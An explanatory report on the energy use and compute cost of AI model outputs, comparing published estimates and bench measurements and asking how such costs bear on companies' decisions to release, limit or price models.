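# Whether compute cost per output should enter model deployment decisions

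## What one output costs and what a deployment decision is

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, code, images or video on request. Many of the best known, including those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, are large language models, which work mainly in text. Each response takes electricity and time on specialised chips, and the company that runs the model bears that cost whether or not the response is useful. Companies and their regulators therefore face the question of whether the cost of a model's outputs, compared with their value, should count when a company decides whether to release the model, how far to limit it, what to charge and when to withdraw it.

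An output is what the model returns for one query, and a query (or prompt) is one request to the model together with its response. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Training, the process that builds the model, happens earlier and has a separate cost.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models handle text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 500-token answer is a little under 400 words.

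Inference has two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores the intermediate results in the chip's memory. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each token needs its own pass through the model, which cannot start until the previous token exists. A 500-token answer therefore takes roughly 500 passes, while the prompt takes one.

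For ordinary questions, the energy a language model uses depends largely on the length of its answer. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a model on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and measured the power it drew above its idle level. When they held the answer at 256 tokens and lengthened the prompt from 16 tokens to 2,048, energy stayed at about 440 joules, give or take 2 per cent. When they held the prompt fixed and lengthened the answer, energy rose almost perfectly linearly, by about 1.72 joules for each extra token (a watt-hour, Wh, is 3,600 joules).

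Very long prompts break this pattern, because prefill compares every token of the prompt with the others and that work grows much faster than the prompt does. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), calculated that a document of 10,000 tokens would raise a ChatGPT query from about 0.3 Wh to 2.5 Wh, and one of 100,000 tokens to almost 40 Wh, though better software could lower those numbers. Long-reasoning queries also need a lot of compute, even when the prompt and final answer are short, because the model writes thousands of intermediate tokens and each one needs its own pass.

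### Why serving many users at once is cheaper

To generate one token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, from its memory. The arithmetic is quick by comparison, so a chip with a single user spends much of decode waiting for data. It still draws power while it waits. *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) puts the idle draw of an Nvidia H100, the A100's successor, at around 120 watts. Batching processes many users' queries on the same chips at once, so that one fetch of the weights can serve the next token of many answers. Commercial services generally use continuous batching, in which a waiting query takes the place of each answer as it finishes, so the batch stays full.

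In *Understanding Efficiency*, an 8-billion-parameter model used 0.12 Wh per request when it handled requests one at a time and 0.0096 Wh on a server that batched them, a 12.5-fold reduction. Spacing the requests evenly, half a second apart, increased the reduction to about 100-fold. Batching does not account for all of this, since the server software included other improvements. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) tests batching more directly and reports that going from one request per batch to eight cut the energy per token by more than 80 per cent in nearly all configurations.

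The savings from batching are limited because every query in a batch needs its own share of the chip's memory, and a long prompt can keep the chip busy on its own. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) found that, with very short answers, batching sixteen requests instead of running one cut energy per token 6.31-fold for prompts of 512 tokens, but only 1.17-fold for prompts of about 4,000. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for each token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, treats this as the central trade-off of the business, in which a provider has to choose a balance between cheap tokens and fast ones.

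A model therefore has no single figure for energy use per token. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) states that energy per token is "not a property of the model alone". It depends on how busy the machines are, how long the prompts and answers are, and the measurement boundary, meaning what the figure counts. Wang and colleagues, for instance, subtracted the chip's idle power, which a company still has to pay for.

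### What the money pays for

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt, including servers and networking, the building, energy, maintenance, labour, land, tax and water. Epoch AI assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment runs at 71 per cent of capacity, and that the data centre's total electricity use is 1.14 times that of its computers. These assumptions imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year, some 7 per cent of the total.

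ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, a newsletter's estimate for a 400-megawatt American site over three years, lands close to that share by a different route:

- chips, $5.6 billion
- construction, $4 billion
- electricity, just under $0.6 billion
- staff on site, about $0.18 billion

These totals are uncertain. The ChinaTalk figures imply roughly $24 billion per gigawatt for chips and construction, whereas Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates about $41 billion for a complete gigawatt campus, with computing equipment making up around two-thirds of the cost at a representative site. Electricity remains a minor item even at the higher estimate, since more expensive equipment reduces its share. How long the chips last matters far more. In Epoch AI's model, the annual cost is about $13 billion if servers last three years and $7 billion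 if they last seven, a difference ten times the whole electricity bill.

None of this includes the cost of developing the model. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at each of three developers it examined, including OpenAI. The rest goes to experiments and models that are never released. A company has to recover its development costs, but answering one more question doesn't increase them.

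### Marginal, average and opportunity cost

Economists distinguish three meanings of "cost". Suppose a bus company spends $120 on the driver, fuel and vehicle for an evening run, and 40 people ride. The average cost, the total divided by the number of passengers, is $3. The marginal cost, the extra cost of one more passenger, is a few cents of fuel, because the bus was going anyway. If a wedding party would have paid $300 to hire the bus that evening, the run also has an opportunity cost of $300, the value of the best other use of the bus. Once the bus is full, the marginal cost jumps, because taking another passenger means leaving somebody behind or sending a second bus.

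Similarly, the average cost of a model's output depends heavily on demand. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) rented a machine with two H100 chips for $13.96 an hour and used it to serve Mixtral 8x7B, a mid-sized open model, at different levels of demand. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second, because the same hourly rent covered about seventeen times as many tokens.

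Vellaisamy and colleagues apply the same split to energy. In their model the energy of one batch is

*E*(*N*) = *E*<sub>fixed</sub> + *N* × *E*<sub>step</sub>

where *N* is the number of tokens in each answer, *E*<sub>fixed</sub> covers processing the prompts and setting up, and *E*<sub>step</sub> is the marginal energy of one further token for every answer in the batch. This has an awkward consequence for anyone who relies on per-token figures. In one test with a small model, lengthening the answers from 10 tokens to 512 cut the energy per token from 7.46 joules to 0.72, which looks like a tenfold gain in efficiency. The batch as a whole used five times as much energy.

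*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should judge inference by its energy use, approximates the marginal monetary cost of a token as the electricity price times power usage effectiveness (PUE) times the energy per token, plus a remainder for all other costs.

A cost test is the rule that a company deploys a model or feature only if its outputs are worth more than they cost to produce. The result depends heavily on which of these costs the company counts. When chips are idle, and especially when the company has already paid for them, one more answer costs little beyond the electricity, so almost anything a user finds mildly useful would pass. When every chip is busy, the same answer displaces another customer's work or the company's own research, so it must be worth much more to pass. Average cost is different again and changes with demand. Two people can therefore agree on every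 figure and still disagree about whether a feature passes, because one assumes idle chips and the other assumes busy ones.

### From watt-hours to dollars

A worked example shows how far apart the quantities are. Take a 500-token answer from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general-purpose model in early 2025 and since overtaken, for which both an energy estimate and a price are public. Epoch AI's figure of 0.3 Wh, a calculation from outside the company, is 0.0003 kWh. At $0.08 per kWh, close to the industrial rate in Epoch AI's data-centre model, the electricity costs

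0.0003 × $0.08 = $0.000024

or about a four-hundredth of a cent. OpenAI's *GPT-4o*, the model's page for developers, lists a price of $10 per million output tokens. The same answer therefore sells for

500 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.005

or half a cent, about 200 times the cost of the electricity. The prompt costs extra, at $2.50 per million tokens, but a short question adds very little.

The cost of the chips lies between the two. Epoch AI's energy estimate assumes that one answer takes about one second on an H100. At the rental price it gives, about $2 an hour, that second costs about $0.00056.

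| For one 500-token GPT-4o answer | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.000024 | Power for chips, servers and cooling |
| Chip rental | about $0.00056 | The above, plus the chips and the building |
| List price | $0.005 | The above, plus development, staff, idle capacity and profit |

The middle row is the least certain, because the one-second figure rests on a rough guess that chips achieve 10 per cent of their theoretical speed in this kind of work. If the true speed is lower, more of the price goes on chips and less on everything else. The gap between electricity cost and price is more certain. Epoch AI says other reasonable assumptions could raise the energy for a typical query to as much as 4 Wh, but even then the electricity would cost $0.00032, a sixteenth of the list price.

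Energy per query and compute cost per output are therefore different quantities, though public debate often merges them. Alex de Vries derived the most widely repeated figure for ChatGPT, 3 Wh per query, in 2023 by converting an estimate of computing cost from the research firm SemiAnalysis into electricity. An answer that uses little energy can still be expensive to provide, because the chips cost many times more than the power. For the same reason, a company's large computing bill does not show that its users consume a proportionate amount of electricity. List prices are a poor guide to either quantity. *Position* points out that they are not marginal costs and that they differ more than tenfold between providers.

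### The range of deployment decisions

A deployment decision is any choice to release, withhold, limit, price, reroute or withdraw a model or one of its features. These decisions range from keeping a model inside the company to releasing it to everyone, free and without limits, and most fall somewhere in between.

OpenAI's products in early 2025 show several ways a company can limit use of its models. Free users of ChatGPT had limited access to GPT-4o and fuller access to GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost developers $0.15 per million input tokens, against $2.50 for GPT-4o. Deep Research, a feature that carries out long research tasks and uses far more computing than a chat answer, was open only to subscribers paying $200 a month, who also had a quota. Developers, who connect their own software to the models, had no free access to GPT-4o, and their cap on requests rose from 500 a minute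 to 10,000 as they spent more. Rerouting, where the company sends a query to a cheaper model than its best one, is a less visible limit.

Withdrawal can also be partial. OpenAI has stopped offering new users fine-tuning, which lets customers adapt a model with their own data. Existing customers can keep training for some months, and the models they have already adapted will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model versions.

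A company might limit a feature because it costs a lot to run, because chips are short, because it wants to sell subscriptions, or because it worries about misuse. Deep Research is expensive to run, so its quota looks like a decision about cost, but the quota alone doesn't establish the reason. OpenAI says it caps developers' usage to keep access fair and reliable.

Whether cost per output should count in deployment decisions depends on how good the energy figures are and whether companies already weigh an output's cost against its value, in written rules or in practice. It also depends on what changes when much of the use is trivial, meaning that the outputs have little value by some stated measure, which people may dispute. This last question matters because of the volume of use. By early 2025, ChatGPT users were sending about a billion messages a day. If each had drawn a 500-token GPT-4o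 answer, the electricity would have cost about $24,000 a day, and the same answers would have cost $5 million a day at list price.

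## Energy per query calculated from outside the companies

Epoch AI's figure of 0.3 Wh for a ChatGPT answer and de Vries's older figure of 3 Wh are both calculations, not data-centre measurements. Outsiders have to calculate because companies disclose too little. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. Companies have also become less open over time about the resources their models use, according to *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025).

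Outside estimates of energy per query all multiply the power that the chips draw by the time the chips spend on an answer. Chip makers publish power ratings, so estimates of power rarely differ by much more than a factor of two. Chip time is harder to estimate because it depends on the size of the model, the length of the answer and the number of users who share the machine, and companies rarely disclose any of these.

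### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

The SemiAnalysis estimate behind de Vries's figure, from February 2023, assumed a model with 175 billion parameters, servers with A100 chips, and long exchanges of 4,000 prompt tokens and 2,000 answer tokens. De Vries converted the chip time into electricity using the servers' maximum power, 800 watts per chip. Calculations from maximum power give only the highest possible figure, as Michigan Engineering (2026) points out. The result, about 2.9 Wh, spread as "ten times a Google search", a comparison based on a number Google gave for its search engine in 2009.

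Epoch AI counted arithmetic instead. A model performs roughly two operations per token for every parameter it uses. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters at a time, out of perhaps 400 billion, because it probably has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each token. A 500-token answer then needs

500 × 2 × 100 billion = 100 trillion operations.

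An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed an answer that needs about 100 trillion operations would take a tenth of a second. Epoch AI assumed the chip runs at 10 per cent of that speed, so the answer takes one second. An H100 with its share of the server and the building draws up to 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI took 70 per cent of that, or 1,050 watts, as typical. The answer therefore uses 1,050 joules, or 0.29 Wh.

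| Assumption | De Vries, from SemiAnalysis (2023) | Epoch AI (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 2,000 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Prompt length | 4,000 tokens | short enough to ignore |
| Parameters used per token | 175 billion | 100 billion |
| Chip | A100 | H100 |
| Power per chip | 800 W, the server's maximum | 1,050 W, 70 per cent of the maximum with overheads |

The shorter answer length matters most, lowering the estimate by a factor of 4. The smaller model lowers it by another 1.75, for a combined factor of about seven, and the faster chip accounts for most of the rest. The assumed power per chip is higher because an H100 draws more than an A100 and Epoch AI also counted the building's overheads. Even 500 tokens is a generous assumption, since answers in a large set of chatbot conversations averaged under 270.

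The drop in estimated energy per query from 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh was partly a correction and partly real progress. Assuming 1,500-word answers was a mistake in 2023, but the chips and models of that year did use more energy per token than those of 2025.

Epoch AI used market prices to check its assumption that chips run at 10 per cent of their top speed. Many firms sell access to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that anyone can download, and competition probably keeps their margins thin. If H100s rented at $2 an hour ran at full speed, a million tokens would cost 22 cents. The average price was $3.50. A provider breaking even at that price would get about 6 per cent of the chip's top speed in the low-precision arithmetic these services use, which equals about 13 per cent of the 989 trillion operations per second in Epoch AI's main calculation. Any profit margin would make the true share higher. The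 result is consistent with the assumption, but it covers only one model at one time.

Fetching weights from memory, which also leaves chips idle, uses most of the energy when a chip serves one user. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy of one operation on an H100 at 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that of moving one bit out of memory at 11.68. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes about 187 picojoules, while the six operations assigned to each weight take about 3. In a batch of fifty users, the fetch takes about as much energy per user as the arithmetic. An operation count doesn't show how many users share each fetch, so Vartziotis and colleagues fit correction factors to published measurements. They intend the result for comparing models at the design stage, not for replacing power measurements, and it covers only the chip.

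### Starting from tokens per second

A more direct route is to ask how many tokens a busy server produces and how much power it draws meanwhile. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, took it, and the journal *Joule* published their paper in 2026. Leaving out a term for future efficiency gains, which they set to 1 for their main results, their equation is

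*E* = PUE × (*P* × *L* ÷ *T*) ÷ 3.6

where *E* is the energy of one query in watt-hours, *P* is the power of the server in kilowatts, *L* is the length of the answer in tokens, and *T* is the number of tokens per second that the server generates for all its users together. *L* ÷ *T* is the server time that one answer uses up. The 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours, and PUE adds cooling and power conversion.

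A server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kW, and 70 per cent of that is 7.14 kW. If it generates 3,000 tokens a second and the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1.2, a 300-token answer would use about 0.24 Wh.

- Server time: 300 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1 seconds
- Energy at the server: 7.14 × 0.1 ÷ 3.6 = 0.198 Wh
- Energy including the building: 0.198 × 1.2 = 0.24 Wh

If the same server generates only 300 tokens a second, because fewer people are using it or its software handles batches badly, the answer takes one second of server time and 2.4 Wh. The estimate is then ten times as large for the same model, question and answer. Differences in throughput are enough to explain most of the spread between public figures for ordinary chat.

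A personal computer is at the inefficient end of this range. In *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, Adolf (2026) divided the peak power of Apple's M5 Ultra desktop, about 300 watts, by the 19.69 tokens a second it generates for a single user, and got about 15 joules per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer from a model of only 27 billion parameters takes about 2 Wh. This is an upper limit, because peak power is higher than average power.

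Oviedo and colleagues estimated energy per query from 10,000 random combinations of inputs. Answer lengths varied around a median of 300 tokens, PUE was mostly between 1.05 and 1.40, and speeds came from Nvidia's published benchmarks of fully loaded servers. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, which they treat as comparable in size to commercial ones, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Estimates for smaller models were far lower, at 0.09 Wh for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Long-reasoning queries, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, used a median of 3.91 Wh (middle half 2.15 to 7.05). One of the three large models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reached 10.6 Wh.

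From this they argue that widely cited figures are 4 to 20 times too high. Their clearest example is an International Energy Agency estimate, calculated without batching, of about 1.25 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B, a mid-sized open model. Their simulation gives 0.06 Wh. However, their range contains most of the measurements they collected from busy test servers, as well as Epoch AI's estimate and the figures that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google have given for their own chatbots.

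All eight authors work for Microsoft, which sells inference and has an interest in a finding that the public overestimates AI's energy use. The speeds come from Nvidia, which sells the chips. These interests are a reason to check the assumptions closely, but the inputs are public and anyone can redo the calculation. Epoch AI also got almost the same answer by a different method, which is some reassurance, although both calculations assume H100s running at about 70 per cent of maximum power.

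Two of the assumptions push the figures down. The benchmarks behind the simulation stop at 4,000 output tokens, and for longer answers the paper holds the speed constant, although in practice it falls as the text grows. More than half of the long-reasoning queries exceed 4,000 tokens, so 3.91 Wh is probably too low, as the paper acknowledges for very long answers.

The per-query figures also describe full servers. The 1.31 multiplier for quiet hours, spare machines and networking is applied only to fleet totals. The median also doesn't reflect the minority of long answers that use much of the energy. The total for a billion ordinary queries a day works out to about 0.7 Wh each, more than twice the median. A company deciding whether a feature pays for itself has to pay for average energy use, including idle machines, so 0.7 Wh is the better number for a cost test.

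### Starting from the speed a customer sees

Nvidia's benchmarks cover only open models. For closed models, whose weights the developers keep secret, outsiders can pay to send requests through an API and record how long the first token takes to arrive and how fast the rest follow. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), of the University of Rhode Island, the University of Tunis and Providence College, combined such timings for 30 models with a statistical guess at the hardware behind each one. They then applied multipliers for each company's data centres to estimate energy use, water use and carbon emissions.

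The method gives 0.42 Wh for a 300-token GPT-4o answer, close to the other estimates. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and DeepSeek-R1 used the most energy, each over 33 Wh for a long prompt. Because the method is the same for every model, the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

A customer sees the speed of one conversation, but the energy per answer depends on the speed of the whole server. Suppose a reply arrives at 60 tokens a second. If 50 people share the server, it generates 3,000 tokens a second and the answer in the worked example takes 0.24 Wh. If five people share it, it generates 300 tokens a second and the same answer takes 2.4 Wh. The customer can't tell which case applies, so outsiders have to assume a level of sharing, and any error in that assumption carries over directly to the energy estimate.

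Similar reasoning lies behind an upper estimate of 40 Wh for a single answer from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Brainpool AI, in a comparison of published figures, says the estimate was worked back from response times and assumed power draw, with wide uncertainty that its makers acknowledge. Oviedo's equation allows a rough test of what 40 Wh would require. An eight-chip server drawing 7.14 kW, with a PUE of 1.2, uses that much in about 17 seconds. One answer would have to take up the entire server for that long, enough time to generate 50,000 tokens at 3,000 a second, or 5,000 tokens at 300 a second. Long reasoning on a lightly shared machine could use 40 Wh, but an ordinary chat reply could not unless GPT-5 runs far less efficiently than the open models in the benchmarks.

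At $2 an hour per chip, those 17 seconds would also cost OpenAI about 7.5 cents. That would matter a lot to a company that gives answers away, but very little to one that charges a dollar for a difficult analysis.

### Matching closed models to open ones

On 29 September 2026, Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, published the most extensive attempt so far. Its founders, Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, also co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission*. The company's method, CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), replaces assumptions about hardware with measurements on stand-ins.

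The group ran more than 20 open models, from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on known chips. It varied the hardware, the batch size and the way the model was split across chips, and recorded speed and energy over 2,400 test runs and 425 million tokens. For each closed model, it then looked for open models that perform similarly. Saporiti (2026), in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*, an article on the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore's data site, says the models are matched mainly on speed. Finally, the group used the power curves of the matched open models to estimate a range for the closed model's energy use.

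Google runs its Gemini models on its own chips, TPUs, and outsiders have no tool to measure how much energy those chips use. For these models, the group instead starts from Google's published figure and scales it by each model's speed.

The headline results are ratios:

- For the same task, the choice of model can change the energy by more than 30 times.
- The most capable versions in a family, such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, use nearly four times as much on average as the light ones, such as Haiku and Terra.
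- For the same model, a typical agent session uses 27 times as much as a typical chat session, and a heavy one more than 100 times as much.
- In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper one has the higher estimated energy.

Saporiti reports that Anthropic's models rank highest among the competitors in energy per query, with a marked gap between Claude Opus 5 and the more powerful Claude Fable 5. When the article appeared in October 2026, the charts did not yet include OpenAI's GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

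These ratios are probably the most useful outside evidence for a company choosing which model should handle which task. Still, CLEER shares part of the problem that Jegham and colleagues faced. Two models can reply at the same speed while dividing their servers among queries very differently, so a developer that leaves its machines half-empty to reply quickly will look, from outside, like one with a small and efficient model. Testing the stand-ins at many batch sizes gives a range for this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

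CLEER also cannot serve as an independent check on the companies, because its makers calibrated it against the few figures that companies have published. If those figures are too low, CLEER's estimates will be too low as well. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News that developers who think the numbers are wrong should "come out and prove it with some actual data."

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assigns every model the same number of tokens, so its results don't reflect the energy a model saves by finishing a job in half as many. Its default PUE is 1.45, an American average. That alone makes estimates about a fifth higher than they would be with the 1.2 in the worked example, though users can change the setting. The dashboard also counts idle capacity, which the per-query figures from Oviedo and colleagues leave out, so two estimates that look contradictory may differ only in what they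 count.

In the Microsoft paper, Oviedo and colleagues expect energy per query to fall 8- to 20-fold through better models, software and chips that are close to use. Sustainable AI Group, however, found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. Both can be right if developers use each efficiency gain to run a larger model, but that is a guess about their motives. The Sustainable AI Group finding suggests that a company can't count on newer models being cheaper to run.

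### Agent sessions

An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and checking the results, without a new instruction for each one. Each step is a separate query that includes the whole history of the session, so a single typed instruction can set off dozens of queries, each with a very long prompt.

Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, calculated energy use from the logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which record every token but not the energy it takes. To get the energy per token, Couch started with Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a query with a 100,000-token prompt and assumed that an output token takes five times as much energy as an input token, because Anthropic charges five times as much for it. That gives about 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. Couch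 assigned cache reads, in which the server re-reads stored intermediate results for text it has already processed, a tenth of the energy of input tokens because they are a tenth of the price.

The median session had 24 queries and 592,000 tokens, and used an estimated 41 Wh. Couch calls this "napkin math" and chose the long-prompt case to be pessimistic. The factors come from GPT-4o, although most of the sessions used Claude Opus 4.5. In a reply, the person who made Epoch AI's estimate suggested checking the whole calculation against Anthropic's revenue. At about $10 billion a year, Couch's energy per dollar implies 85 megawatts for inference, which is plausible for a company with more than a gigawatt of capacity. The check is loose, but it makes a tenfold underestimate unlikely, since 850 megawatts would have left little room for training.

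In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, an August 2026 article on the climate-science website Skeptical Science, Zeke Hausfather estimated the energy consumed by eight weeks of his own heavier AI use. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 queries and 3.2 billion tokens. His central estimate is 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt. At the per-prompt rate for chat, the same prompts would have consumed about 0.3 kWh.

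| Estimate | What it covers | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | Median session: 24 queries, 592,000 tokens | 41 Wh |
| Watershed, via Skeptical Science | A workflow of 5 to 50 queries to a leading model | 50 to 500 Wh |
| Skeptical Science | One typed prompt: 12 queries, 2.9 million tokens | 150 Wh (60 to 290) |
| Andy Masley, via Skeptical Science | A 100,000-token session with Claude Opus | about 459 Wh |
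| Skeptical Science | Median session: over 100 queries, about 10 million tokens | 600 Wh (250 to 1,200) |

Much of the spread here comes from differences in how people work. Couch and Hausfather nearly agree per token, at about 70 and 53 Wh per million. The figure from an online calculator by Masley, a writer on AI and energy, implies a much higher rate of about 4,600 Wh per million tokens, unless its 100,000 tokens count only the length of the conversation and not the model's repeated reading of it.

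The agreement between the other two is weaker evidence than it looks. Hausfather applied three published sets of factors to the token counts and got between 70 and 330 kWh. One of the three sets is Couch's, and another infers energy from Anthropic's prices, as Couch partly did. If prices are a poor guide to energy use, all of these estimates will be wrong together. Sustainable AI Group found that the cheaper model used more energy in one comparison out of five, so prices are sometimes a poor guide. *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?* (Wickham, 2026) partly avoids this problem by starting from hardware. Wickham calculated the power per token for the open model Kimi K3 on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, drawing about 12.7 kW. To cover other models, though, Wickham had to assume that environmental impact rises in step with the bill.

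The largest unknown is how much energy a cache read takes, which nobody outside the companies knows. Cache reads made up 96 per cent of Hausfather's tokens, while the text the model wrote made up about 0.4 per cent. Assuming that a cache read takes 25 per cent of the energy of fresh input, rather than 1 per cent, raises the estimate for the median session from 0.25 kWh to 1.2 kWh.

An agent's energy use can't be estimated from its output tokens alone, because most of the energy goes to reading input. Oviedo and colleagues suggest this approximation, while noting that it omits the extra energy used for tools and long histories. Hausfather's agents wrote about 13 million tokens. At 0.31 Wh per 300 tokens, that comes to about 13 kWh, less than a tenth of the central estimate.

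In *Energy use of AI inference*, which reviews the Microsoft paper, David Mytton concludes that energy per query is becoming a less useful measure and that energy per completed task would be better. A cost test should likewise measure cost per completed task, because the customer values the finished job, not the individual steps. An agent that uses 600 Wh to fix a fault may be better value than a chatbot that uses 0.3 Wh and doesn't fix it.

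Couch's typical working day with Claude Code uses an estimated 1,300 Wh. At $0.08 per kWh, that electricity costs about 10 cents, while the day's tokens cost $15 to $20 at list price. Electricity is well under 1 per cent of the token price, close to the share for a GPT-4o answer, partly because Couch's method ties energy to price. If the true energy use were five times higher, the electricity would still cost only about 50 cents.

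## Energy per query measured on test machines

In a bench test, researchers run an open model on chips they control, record the electricity the chips use while the model answers a fixed set of prompts, and divide by the number of prompts. They know the chip, the answer lengths and the number of requests in each batch, which outsiders studying a commercial service have to assume.

Most test machines measure energy with the power sensors inside the chips. In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these readings with a common shortcut, which multiplies a chip's rated power by the running time. The shortcut nearly always overestimated energy use. In the worst case, a small coding model on an H100, the estimate was 4.1 times the measured energy. De Vries's 3 Wh figure uses the same shortcut. According to The ML.ENERGY Newsletter (March 2026), short jobs and back-to-back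 trials are hard to measure accurately even with sensors.

### One query at a time, or many at once

Luccioni and Gamazaychikov, the founders of Sustainable AI Group, also led AI Energy Score, which rates models from one to five stars for energy efficiency, like the energy labels on refrigerators. For each of ten tasks, such as writing text or generating images, the project assembled 1,000 prompts and ran every model through them ten times on H100s. Models answered one query at a time, because batch size changes energy use so much that different batch sizes would hide the differences between models.

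ML.ENERGY, a University of Michigan project, tries to reproduce a busy service. Its researchers use vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and submit all the prompts at once so that a queue forms and the batch stays full. They ignore the start and end of the run, when the batch is only partly full, and calculate

*E* = (*E*<sub>steady</sub> ÷ *T*<sub>steady</sub>) × *L*

where *E* is the energy of one answer, *E*<sub>steady</sub> is the energy the chips used while the batch was full, *T*<sub>steady</sub> is the number of tokens they generated in that time, and *L* is the average length of an answer in tokens.

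Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the energy use of 46 models in 1,858 configurations. On one B200, the successor to the H100, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 used 0.151 joules per token in batches of 512 requests. Its chat answers averaged 627 tokens, so the average answer took about 95 joules, or 0.026 Wh.

A single-query test is realistic for someone running a model privately, but it leaves a shared chip mostly idle. This matters for a star rating because the test can rank models in the wrong order. Microsoft's Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini, yet Chung and colleagues found in 2025 that it can use less energy in large batches. Mini needs three times as much memory for each request's intermediate results, so fewer requests fit on the chip.

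In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Mixtral 8x7B with batched queries on servers with four H100s. It used about as much energy per token as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. On the December 2025 AI Energy Score leaderboard, however, it used 35 times as much energy per query as Llama 3.1 8B.

The two projects' numbers differ more than their views do. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform where Luccioni worked, said in a post about the energy use of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models that batching would further improve the models' efficiency. Chung and colleagues wrote that the single-query leaderboard isn't wrong and serves a different purpose.

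### Why results for one model differ forty-fold

The two designs gave results that differ by a factor of 43 for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Oviedo and colleagues list 1.72 Wh per query from AI Energy Score and 0.04 Wh from version 3.0 of the ML.ENERGY leaderboard, which came out in February 2026. In a separate 2025 measurement, under conditions close to a commercial service, Caravaca found 0.08 Wh for a 300-token answer.

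The 1.72 Wh figure seems to belong to the older Llama 3 70B, which has that value on the AI Energy Score leaderboard. The mix-up probably makes little difference, because the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored 17.33 and 17.38 Wh per thousand queries.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a smaller, sixfold gap for Llama 3.1 70B. One test-machine study got about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour and another about 3,600, or 1.72 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt. Of the four test-machine studies the paper reviews, only AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY are recent enough to include the model, so 0.28 Wh is presumably an older ML.ENERGY result. It may include an allowance for cooling and other equipment, because the paper mentions that *MIT Technology Review* doubled ML.ENERGY's figures to cover them. Even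 half of 0.28 Wh is more than three times the 2026 figure, which suggests that newer software and larger batches also made a difference.

Differences in what was measured explain none of the 43-fold gap, because AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY both count only the energy of the AI chips. They do matter when comparing either figure with one for a whole data centre. According to Elsworth and colleagues, AI Energy Score suggests adding 30 per cent for the host computer and then applying a PUE of 1.2, which would raise 1.72 Wh to 2.7 Wh and 0.04 Wh to 0.06 Wh. The allowance for the host may be low. Using TokenPowerBench, which measures the processor, memory and whole server as well as the chips, Niu and colleagues found that the chips typically took more than 60 per cent of the energy. The rest of the server therefore typically uses less than two-thirds as much energy as the chips, but possibly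 well over 30 per cent as much.

**Number precision** explains little or nothing either. Developers can store each weight in 16 bits or, with some loss of precision, in 8, which halves the data the chip has to fetch. Both projects ran this model in 16 bits. Many commercial services use 8, so Oviedo and colleagues divided AI Energy Score's 1.72 Wh by 1.7 to make it comparable, which gave 1.01 Wh. Measurements on test machines suggest this correction is too large. Niu and colleagues measured a saving of about 30 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. In 2026, Chung and colleagues found a median saving of 11 per cent in batches of more than 64 requests, but in batches of 8 to 16 the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons. Using 8-bit numbers might therefore save no energy in a single-query test.

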